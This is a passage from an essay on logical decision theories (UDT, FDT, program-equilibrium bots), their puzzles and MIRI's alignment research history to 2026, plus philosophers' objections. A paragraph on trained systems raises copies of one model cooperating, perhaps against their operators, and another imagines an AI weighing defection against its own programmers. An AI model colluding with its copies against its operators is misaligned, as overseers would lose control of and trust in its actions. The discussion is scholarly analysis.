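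The 2009 version had a bug. Suppose experimenters toss a coin, show it to the agent and offer her a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay her nothing if the two choices differ. If she believes she would have taken $10 on the other side, she takes $10 now, because taking $20 would get her nothing. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, Dai fixed this by having the agent choose a whole *policy*, which assigns an action to every observation she might make. She then picks the best of the four possible policies, which is to take $20 either way. Dai published the correction in February 2010, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*.

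In the notation used for the older theories, an agent who follows the corrected UDT chooses the policy π with the highest value of

U(π) = Σ u(*o*) × P(*o* | π)

where P is the probability she assigned before making any observations. The bar means that she conditions on the policy as EDT conditions on an act. TDT, with its diagrams and interventions, is closer to CDT.

Following a policy can require acting at a loss. In an example from LessWrong, Alice has let it be known that she will hunt down and beat up anyone who steals from her, and Bob steals something small. A causal agent would let it go, because the theft is over and revenge takes effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft costs Alice $100 and revenge costs her another $500. If Bob always robs people who let it go, but robs people who take revenge only 1% of the time, the policy of taking revenge costs her $6 on average instead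 of $100. Under UDT she therefore takes revenge on the rare occasions when Bob does steal.

If both sides reason like this, each has a reason to commit to a tough policy before thinking about what the other will do. These "commitment races" are among the unsolved problems listed in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

An updateless agent's choice also depends heavily on which probabilities she refuses to revise. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the chance of meeting No-mega, and suppose the agent otherwise meets Omega. Being a payer is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × *p*, so the agent should be a payer only if *p* is below about 33%. An updateless agent who began with a higher figure would refuse Omega even though she could see that it was not No-mega.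 Another commenter thought it was obviously wrong to rely on an old probability when one has a better one. Dai's agent accepts that drawback in return for never wishing that she had committed herself earlier.

### Cooperation by proof

Dai did not specify how his agent's "mathematical intuition subroutine" would work out what follows from each possible output. LaVictoire and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, replaced this intuition with formal proof in their prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code.

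If such a program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, an extra space in one copy would make both defect. The group studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so they might both search in vain and defect. The researchers showed that they cooperate, using a result from 1955 called Löb's theorem. According to this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

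1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates.

The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so different people can write them in different ways. No opponent can exploit a FairBot, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. If an opponent is going to defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so the FairBot defects too.

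FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it a higher score. A refinement called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBots and other PrudentBots, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each program must have access to the other's real code, and must have either unlimited time to search or a limit long enough to find the proof. The opponent must also be simple enough for its behaviour to be provable, and few large programs are. No program does best against every opponent. For example, one could write an opponent that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. A program could gain that opponent's cooperation only by letting the unconditional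 defector exploit it.

FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares expected utilities, so it doesn't implement TDT or UDT. But two FairBots will cooperate even if their code is quite different, while two TDT agents can fail to cooperate if they are running their algorithm on different inputs.

### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares combined TDT's diagrams with Dai's refusal to update. An agent who follows FDT regards her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs and observations and returns an act. She asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems *subjunctively depends* on a function if both compute it. The outputs of two pink calculators doing the same sum are linked in this way, but their colours are not, because if one had been green, the other would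 still be pink.

In simplified notation, CDT and FDT differ as follows:

- CDT: U(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) × P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*))
- FDT: U(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) × P(*o* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*))

Here *x* is everything the agent has observed and *F* is her decision function. The causal agent intervenes on her act, while the functional agent intervenes on the output of her function, as in TDT. The causal agent also revises her probabilities in light of *x*, while the functional agent uses *x* only to identify which output she is choosing. If the functional agent sees a full box, she is choosing what her function returns when the input is "full box". She does not set the probability of seeing a full box to 1, because that probability may depend on her choice.

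*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the effects of these two changes. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, the refusal to update is what leads to one-boxing, and a version of CDT that chose a decision rule without updating would also take one box. To cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent must also treat her copy's choice as a logical consequence of her own. Otherwise she would expect her copy's rule to stay the same if she changed hers.

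FDT and UDT give the same answers to the usual problems, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Dai about how to work out the consequences of an output. Yudkowsky and Soares use a diagram of what depends on what, and concede that they have no general method for drawing one. Dai doesn't endorse these diagrams and hopes for a method based on conditional probabilities, according to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong. Like Dai, Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to choose whole policies, but they set this aside in the 2017 paper because it makes no difference to the problems they discuss there.

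### Paying in town and leaving money on the table

At the cash machine, the hitchhiker who follows FDT chooses what her function returns when she is in town. Returning "pay" costs her about $11,000 on average, compared with $990,000 for "don't pay", so she pays even though she is already safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the transparent version of Newcomb's problem is exactly the same. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it forecasts that the agent will leave the other $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. It is right 99% of the time. Suppose that the agent would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty. Her two options on seeing it full are then worth the following:

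| Her choice on seeing a full box | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

A causal or evidential agent who sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. The functional agent compares the figures in the last column and leaves the $1,000. Critics such as Schwarz think leaving it is plainly irrational.

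Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many of the same people would pay the driver, and that the difference may come from how the stories are told. The reader pictures money in a box in one story and a death in the desert in the other. Failing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. Their reply is a fair challenge to anyone who pays the driver out of self-interest, but it has less force against people who would pay out of gratitude or because they had promised, since nobody owes the predictor anything.

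### Termites and blackmail

CDT and EDT both go wrong in the hitchhiker and transparent-boxes problems. Yudkowsky and Soares use XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein had published in 2015, as a case in which only the evidential agent goes wrong. The name comes from the logical operation "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

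- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this. When it arrives, an evidential agent reasons that if she pays, the house must be sound, and if she refuses, it must be infested. She would rather learn that she had lost $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays.

Her payment has no effect on the termites. Suppose that the chance of an infestation is 1%:

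| | How often the letter comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 99% of the time | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | 1% of the time | $10,000 |

People who would pay nearly always get the letter, and it is always good news. The predictor can collect $1,000 from them repeatedly just by finding good news to tell them. The tickle defence, which can rescue EDT in the chewing-gum case, does not help here because the agent pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge.

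Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The causal agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites. That would make the predictor wrong, although she knows he never is. The functional agent thinks that if she were someone who pays, the predictor would not have sent the letter to an infested house.

Only the functional agent also refuses ordinary blackmail, though not always. In another of the paper's cases, a blackmailer and her victim will each lose $1,000,000 if a secret comes out, so the blackmailer acts only if she predicts that the victim will pay $1,000 to stop it. If she sometimes wrongly predicts payment, people who would refuse will occasionally suffer the full loss. At an error rate of 0.09%, they lose $900 on average, less than the $1,000 that payers lose, so the functional agent refuses. Above 0.1%,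 the functional agent pays. FDT therefore doesn't support a blanket rule of ignoring threats, such as the one Yudkowsky gave in his reply to Roko.

Yudkowsky and Soares's last objection to CDT uses a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, but Death has already predicted perfectly where he will be. A functional agent accepts that he will die either way, so he stays and saves the $1,000. A causal agent who expects to stay thinks he would be safer in Aleppo, but if he then expects to flee, he thinks he would be safer in Damascus.

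The philosopher James Joyce proposed that such an agent should settle into a state of indifference, which on these figures means a 50.05% chance of staying. Suppose someone offers the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of survival, which he values at about $500,000. He turns it down because he calculates as though his own choice were already independent of Death's and gave him about the same chance. This is one of the more damaging results for CDT in the paper, because he knows that his choice isn't independent.

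### The five theories compared

The table shows what an agent who follows each theory does in six problems. The evidential agent doesn't use the tickle defence.

| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Chewing gum | Chews | Abstains | Chews | Chews | Chews |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
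| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| XOR blackmail, on getting the letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. TDT's answers to the hitchhiker problem and XOR blackmail assume that the agent lets her observations vary with her output. If she held them fixed, she would keep her money once in town and pay the blackmailer. UDT's answer in the gum case assumes that the agent finds no link between her program's output and her genes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss counterfactual mugging in the 2017 paper, but under their formula the agent pays, because the coin toss doesn't change the probabilities she uses.

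TDT, UDT and FDT also share a weakness that the table doesn't show. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a population made up mostly of agents who follow TDT or UDT, with a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that 10% are causal agents and the payoffs are from Hofstadter's game, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector. The majority cooperate and get 2.7 on average, which beats the 1 they would get if they all defected. The causal agents defect and get 4.6, which is awkward for the other theories if winning is the test of a decision theory.

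LessWrong groups these theories as logical decision theories, under which people should choose as if they controlled the logical output of their decision procedure. TDT's own developers, including Yudkowsky, have moved on to FDT, and the 2017 paper lists Yudkowsky's 2010 paper as one of several earlier works with similar ideas. Nobody seems to have announced the change, and the *Timeline of decision theory* still lists its date as something to find out.

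Since 2017, most people who still say "TDT" have meant FDT or UDT, or haven't distinguished between them. This is usually harmless, but it causes confusion when an argument depends on whether the agent should set aside something she has already seen.

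## Decision theory as alignment research at MIRI, 2014 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT at MIRI as part of its work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human interests. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, a research programme that included decision theory and studied mathematically how an ideal agent would reason and choose. It isn't obvious why building a safe machine would require understanding Newcomb's problem, and MIRI's researchers gave more than one reason.

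### Why designers might need a theory of good decisions

Soares and Fallenstein set out the fullest argument in a paper first released as a technical report in 2014. They began with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. In a simulation, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

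A machine more capable than its designers will also meet situations that they never tested or imagined, and its mistakes could be catastrophic. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers need to be very confident that such a machine will make good decisions.
2. Tests can't make them confident enough, because the machine will face situations unlike the tests.
3. So they need a theoretical reason to expect good decisions even in situations they haven't foreseen.
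4. They can't have one unless they can say exactly what a good decision is.
5. Neither EDT nor CDT says this correctly.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that takes a description of a world and an agent in it, and returns the best action available to that agent. Nobody could run this procedure, but it would serve as a standard for practical programs to approximate. They thought people who couldn't state the standard were probably not ready to write the approximations.

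For the fifth step, they relied partly on puzzles like those in the earlier sections. In their version of XOR blackmail, an AI that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. On average, a trader that follows EDT loses $100.2 million, while one that would refuse to pay loses $600,000.

They also found faults in EDT that matter especially for computer programs. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take only one action. Given an accurate enough description of that world, all other actions have probability zero, and EDT can't evaluate those actions because probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its hardware.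 Taking the best action would then be evidence that something had damaged the program, so EDT may rank the poor action higher.

CDT requires a causal diagram in which the agent's action is a single event that one can set to different values. But a program's action arises from many transistors, perhaps spread over several machines, and a long calculation might overheat them. It isn't clear how to draw a diagram that includes such effects.

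CDT also ignores what people can infer from a program's code. Suppose an AI is in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate, and who cooperate when they expect it to. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, the AI's average payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
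- Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

A causal agent still defects, because it treats the programmers' prediction as fixed. This case is more realistic than Newcomb's problem, since programmers do study the systems they build.

The first three steps of the argument are persuasive, but the fourth is weaker. A standard that nobody can run would help certify a real machine only if someone could also show that the machine stays close to it when it matters, and that might be the harder task. The circuit also doesn't show that decision theory in particular is needed. The algorithm found a good way to get a high score, and even the best possible account of rational choice would not have helped Bird and Layzell foresee the radio.

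### Should designers program an AI to use it?

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that anyone should install FDT in a machine. Discussions of MIRI's work often run together these claims:

- Designers should program an AI to follow TDT or one of its successors.
- A capable enough AI will come to follow such a theory whatever its designers do.
- Studying the puzzles makes researchers less confused about reasoning and choice, and so better able to build safe AI.

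If capable machines adopt FDT on their own, nobody has to program it into them. Studying the theory might be useful even if no machine ever uses it.

In 2009, when he wanted a foundation for friendly AI, Yudkowsky's view was close to the claim about programming. By 2018 he held it only for some machines. The AI researcher Michael Cohen told him that a superintelligent agent using causal decision theory (CDT) and given the right goals would have a more than 99% chance of securing humanity's future. Yudkowsky replied that people could plausibly get away with using CDT in their first very capable AI if it had a limited task, considered only things near it in space, time and probability, and could not rewrite itself freely. He thought CDT was unsuitable for ambitious designs, such as one based on coherent extrapolated volition, because an agent using a logical decision theory could take almost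 everything the CDT agent had.

Yudkowsky's example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the second player is known to refuse anything below $9.99, a causal agent moving first offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, because it doesn't think its choice influences that policy. Yudkowsky argued that any program the causal agent wrote to replace itself would be equally exploitable, since the other player could foresee that program too.

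Cohen answered that a machine powerful enough to make humanity safe could also stop such rivals from being built. Another participant pointed out that the rival would have to know the replacement program's history, which the program could try to hide. Cohen's reply seems right about rivals on Earth. That leaves only agents the machine can't suppress, such as distant civilisations, and nobody knows whether any of them bargain like this.

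Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, also treated decision theory as a design problem when he answered questions online in November 2019, speaking for himself. Asked why academic philosophers were unenthusiastic about MIRI's theories, he guessed that they were less interested than he was in writing down a theory that would have good results if he built an agent to use it. Someone sympathetic to CDT replied that he wouldn't build an AI that always acted on it either, so people may agree about what to build even when they disagree about what is rational.

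MIRI's researchers used "FDT" to name a group of theories. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 discussion with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Bensinger said the name probably covered approaches like UDT but not TDT.

### Would an AI adopt it unaided?

Soares and Fallenstein denied this for machines that start with CDT, since such a machine would rewrite itself into "son of CDT" and stop there. They therefore argued that giving a machine the right preferences is not enough. Two machines with the same preferences and information can act differently because they calculate differently what would have happened if they had chosen otherwise, and neither has a reason by its own standards to adopt the other's method.

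Rationalists still disagree about how far intelligent agents would converge on the same decision theory. Some think a decision theory is like a set of values, which intelligent agents need not come to share. Others expect partial agreement, just as people who start with different probabilities come to agree as evidence accumulates, provided that nobody ruled out the truth from the start. There is little research on which kinds of agent would end up with which theory.

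Wei Dai would have preferred a machine that worked out decision theory for itself by doing philosophy well. Yudkowsky had rejected that kind of plan in 2012, arguing that people who don't know how to solve a philosophical problem have no good reason to trust a program to solve it. Dai also worries that a machine might do the philosophy badly, for instance by weakening its own bargaining position while still thinking.

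If capable machines don't converge on a logical decision theory, Yudkowsky's argument about the ultimatum game is somewhat weaker. The argument requires a powerful rival that already uses such a theory. Somebody would have to build that rival, or it would have to develop from something other than an agent that uses causal decision theory.

### Does studying it make researchers less confused?

Bensinger wrote in 2018 that MIRI's researchers worked on subjects such as counterfactuals and coordination because the problems there showed that people didn't understand good reasoning very well, not because they wanted to make sure that future AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". Evolution produced humans who can reason about chance without knowing probability theory, and engineers might produce a similar machine by trial and error. But they would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs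 would be safe or to find the causes of faults. Soares compared the work to discovering the law of gravity, which looks nothing like building a rocket but makes it much easier to build one.

In 2019 Bensinger added that fear of someone mistakenly building CDT into an AI had never been the main reason for the research. He didn't mind if a machine came to reason well by accident, provided it was safe and people could still see the features that made it safe. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's introduction of the subject in 2009, when he presented CDT's instability as a reason not to build an AI on it. Either the emphasis had changed, or different people at MIRI had different reasons for the research.

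Yudkowsky combined the two ideas in his exchange with Cohen. He argued that even people who plan to build a limited causal agent should understand the more sophisticated theory, so that they know which kinds of thinking to keep the machine away from. He said he would trust a programmer who chose a simple sorting method after understanding a more complicated one, but not one who chose it because it was the best she could understand.

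The claim about confusion is the most modest of the three and the hardest to test. The comparison to gravity is flattering, because the theory of gravity turned out to be exact and useful. A fairer test is which confusions the research has removed. The work on programs that read each other's code removed one by showing that two programs can cooperate without being identical. But the theory still has no general account of what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output, the question Soares and Fallenstein most wanted to answer.

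### Trained systems

In the discussion of Bensinger's 2018 remarks, a machine-learning researcher explained why he didn't plan to switch to decision theory. He expected people to build the first powerful AI systems with deep learning, in which a training process adjusts the numbers in a large network until its outputs score well. Nobody writes down the rule the finished system uses to make choices, so there was no obvious way to apply MIRI's results. He thought people could learn almost nothing from UDT about AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players at the board game Go.

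He doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning existed. If it did, researchers would have to find it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning before powerful systems arrived by other means. He thought people could probably make moderately powerful systems safe by working directly on their training, and then use them to help with the theory.

One reply was that advanced AI might still need UDT even though AlphaGo didn't use it. Older theories of probability, games and choice had helped people understand how to build such game-playing programs, and a successful new theory might have a similar influence. The critic accepted that he would be wrong if this happened before the first powerful systems, but said it would surprise him if those systems were close.

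He was right on this point. Companies have built very capable systems by training them, and MIRI gave up on finishing the theory in time. That doesn't show that the theory was unnecessary. When MIRI (2025) posted a fundraising appeal on a forum for effective altruists, one of its employees argued in the discussion that training makes alignment harder. MIRI had warned that a machine would be difficult to align even if its designers understood every part, and today's designers don't understand the parts.

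Decision theory also has a more ordinary use with trained systems. Companies can run many copies of one model, and predicting whether the copies would cooperate, perhaps against their operators, raises the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. Some rationalists say that people who assume CDT keep predicting the copies' behavior badly. Others reply that no new theory is needed, only knowledge of what each theory recommends and how the models actually behave. The second view is more convincing, because training may not have given a network any consistent decision theory. A company could train a model to take one box in every published version of Newcomb's problem and still not know how the model would treat its copies.

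### From research to advocacy

In a strategy update written by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, MIRI (2024) divided its history roughly as follows:

| Years | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities, including the rationalist community |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent Foundations, and helping the wider alignment field to start |
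| 2017 to 2020 | A new set of research directions with more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

Agent Foundations was no longer MIRI's main focus by the year the FDT paper appeared. In December 2020, Soares announced that the engineering-heavy research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". He was not referring to its work on decision theory. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

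MIRI gave two main reasons for turning to policy. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and in 2023 the public and politicians took warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn on when AI would reach roughly human-level generality, and their median estimate was nine years away. Yudkowsky and Soares had also come to believe that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, named public communication and policy change as the new top priority.

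Some people objected. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, wrote in a note to the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that it should draw on Agent Foundations to support regulation. A reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of whom shared the same basic assumptions, and thought this was too little evidence to justify despair.

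In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had grown more doubtful that its work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the researchers a different focus or hosting them as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development wouldn't fund the research that a halt would allow time for. Bensinger answered that MIRI still funded some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in the team's work to keep supporting it. He thought the work did more good than harm.

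MIRI dropped the research because time was short, and nobody there announced that the arguments for FDT had failed. The employee who commented in 2025 still called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The employee was giving a personal opinion and judging success by the team's influence on other researchers, not by any effect on the AI systems that companies have built.

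### Who still works on it

MIRI did not change its strategy for lack of money. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. In its next appeal, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and budgeted about $8 million for 2026. The 2026 budget included $2.3 million for research, but MIRI counted most of its AI governance work as research and said that it supported only "a small amount" of technical alignment research. It listed Yudkowsky and Soares among roughly seven communications staff. MIRI sought $6 million in the appeal and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

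MIRI's updates in the autumn of 2026 included a collection of Chinese government statements on AI, a news service called AI StopWatch and an offer of 1,000 free electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but none of the updates was about decision theory.

The researchers who left had to find their own funding. Abram Demski, who had worked on decision theory at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly, though he didn't expect it to become his main income.

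By September 2026, Jeremy Gillen had announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that an organisation called Resolution would employ him, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni to continue in the spirit of MIRI's group. The team planned to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior staff later. Elsewhere, Caspar Oesterheld was still working on cooperation between programs that can read or simulate each other.

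Gillen's reason for the new team is close to the one Soares and Fallenstein gave in 2014. He wrote that people who build AI, unlike engineers in most fields, can't reason precisely about untested situations. But he described the goal as a new theory for understanding minds, which is much broader than a rule for making choices.

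## Philosophers' objections to its verdicts, 2018 to 2026

Academic philosophers asked whether FDT gives good advice, whereas MIRI's researchers wanted to know whether it would help people build safe machines. In 2018 one of the philosophers, Wolfgang Schwarz, took the unusual step of publishing his referee's report on the FDT paper, which a philosophy journal had just rejected. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises the paper's presentation and also calls several of the theory's recommendations insane.

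### A dollar to avoid ruin

In one of Schwarz's cases, a man has a secret that would ruin him, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. He is sure he will never face anything similar again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. A man who follows FDT refuses, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it.

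As in the FDT paper's own blackmail case, the advice to refuse depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the advice holds only when she mistakenly blackmails refusers less than once in a million times.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. But he doesn't think this is the right test, and would rather ask which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By that standard, someone who is already being blackmailed does better by paying.

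He also suggests making agents resist blackmail by changing what they care about. A proud man might prefer to ruin the blackmailer along with himself, and CDT would then recommend refusing. Two prisoners who care about each other's sentences will both stay silent. This is a plausible account of how evolution produced people who keep promises and take revenge. It is less useful to an engineer, because a machine with a sense of pride has a new goal and may pursue it in situations unrelated to blackmail.

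In a stranger case, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he might never have been born, so under FDT he should have them.

Suppose, for example, that his existence is worth 100 to him and having children would reduce that by 40. Suppose also that he would have had only a 50% chance of being born if FDT recommended against having children. If he follows FDT, he compares 60 for having children with 50 for not having them, and so has them. If he follows causal decision theory, he takes his existence as given, compares 60 with 100, and stays childless.

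The father did not predict what his son would do, so an engineer who designed the son to follow CDT would give him a better life without making his birth any less likely. This holds even if, as a defender of FDT could say, the figure of 100 leaves out all the sons who were never born. The man in Procreation makes himself miserable because of what FDT would have recommended to somebody else, whereas the blackmail victim's own disposition affects how the blackmailer treats him. Procreation therefore counts against FDT even for people who think the best choice is the one that the best disposition would produce.

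### The box with a bomb in it

The philosopher William MacAskill published the best-known counterexample in 2019, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box.

A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, Left or Right. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the agent was expected to take Right, and put nothing in Left otherwise. The predictor made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

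Suppose that the agent considers burning to death as bad as losing $1 billion, and that the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing a bomb. If she found Left empty, she would take it and pay nothing. Her two possible responses to a bomb then have these costs:

| Response to seeing a bomb | Average cost, judged in advance | Cost once she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0.000000000000001 | $1,000,000,000 |
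| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

The first figure is $1 billion multiplied by the chance of a mistake. Someone who would take Right nearly always finds a bomb and pays the $100. Both sides can accept every number in the table, but FDT agents use the middle column and take Left, while causal and evidential agents use the last column and take Right. On these figures, FDT would also recommend Right if the predictor made a mistake more than about once in ten million cases.

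MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle, and he considers its advice in Bomb much less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

Abram Demski, then at MIRI, replied below MacAskill's post that the advice isn't bizarre, because people who would take Left will almost never see a bomb. He compared an agent who does see one to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains when she loses. But the gambler has already lost her money, whereas the agent can still save her life by paying $100.

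Another defender of FDT described almost exactly that case. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $200 or lose $100. Either side can back out after the flip, and the predictor will pay you only if it predicted that you would have paid after losing. People who would pay gain $50 on average, and people who would back out gain nothing. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you back out once you have lost, so you will never collect any winnings. The principle therefore leaves its followers worse off in this case, as CDT does in the hitchhiker case, but it doesn't follow that anyone should burn to death to avoid that.

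A commenter on the post noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left-hand box, her choice shows nothing about how the real agent would respond to a bomb, so the real agent can take Right even under UDT. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real agent may not be able to tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person would still take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is simulated, the simulation will end whatever she does. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it ranks entire histories of the world without marking one of the people in them as "me". The commenter thought this was a difficulty in applying UDT to humans, but not in designing an AI, which needn't be selfish.

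People who prefer CDT have also taken an interest in the idea that one might be the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks whether this possibility could lead a causal agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem, since a simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the same idea as a defence of FDT. He stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows that she is the real agent.

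### How the predictor knows

MacAskill also argued that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing was a large part of its appeal. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and English people both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so an agent who follows FDT treats the link between her prediction and its choice as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill doubted that the case for one-boxing depends on the predictor's method.

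Demski was sympathetic to the worry that FDT recommends two-boxing too often, but he wasn't sure that people should take one box when the prediction is so crude. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), the main defence of FDT in a philosophy journal, Levinstein and Soares accept two-boxing in a similar case, where the predictor looks only at eye colour. But they also write that if Death reliably predicts where someone will go, his decision depends on her algorithm whatever method he uses, even if he consults an appointment book. A predictor who used eye colour could be right 99% of the time, so reliability can't be enough to make a prediction depend on the agent's algorithm. They acknowledge that FDT needs a more general account of when it does.

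MacAskill raises a related objection, that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. If a brain lesion makes people take one box and also, by some mechanical process, causes money to appear in box B, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead an observer looks at the lesion, works out what the person will do and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends taking one. MacAskill imagines a series of observers, each slightly more sophisticated than the last. At some point a tiny physical difference must turn the observer into a predictor and reverse FDT's advice.

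Demski replied that every theory of this type has thresholds. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse which is better. Likewise, a small change in what causes what can reverse CDT's advice. This is a good answer if the agent's confidence changes gradually. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $100 if she sees a 0.09% chance that the prediction depends on her computation, and one-boxing is better by $100 if she sees a 0.11% chance, so little is at stake near the threshold. The answer is weaker if each observer either does or doesn't compute the agent's function, because one small change could then alter the value of one-boxing by $1,000,000.

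### Acts and policies

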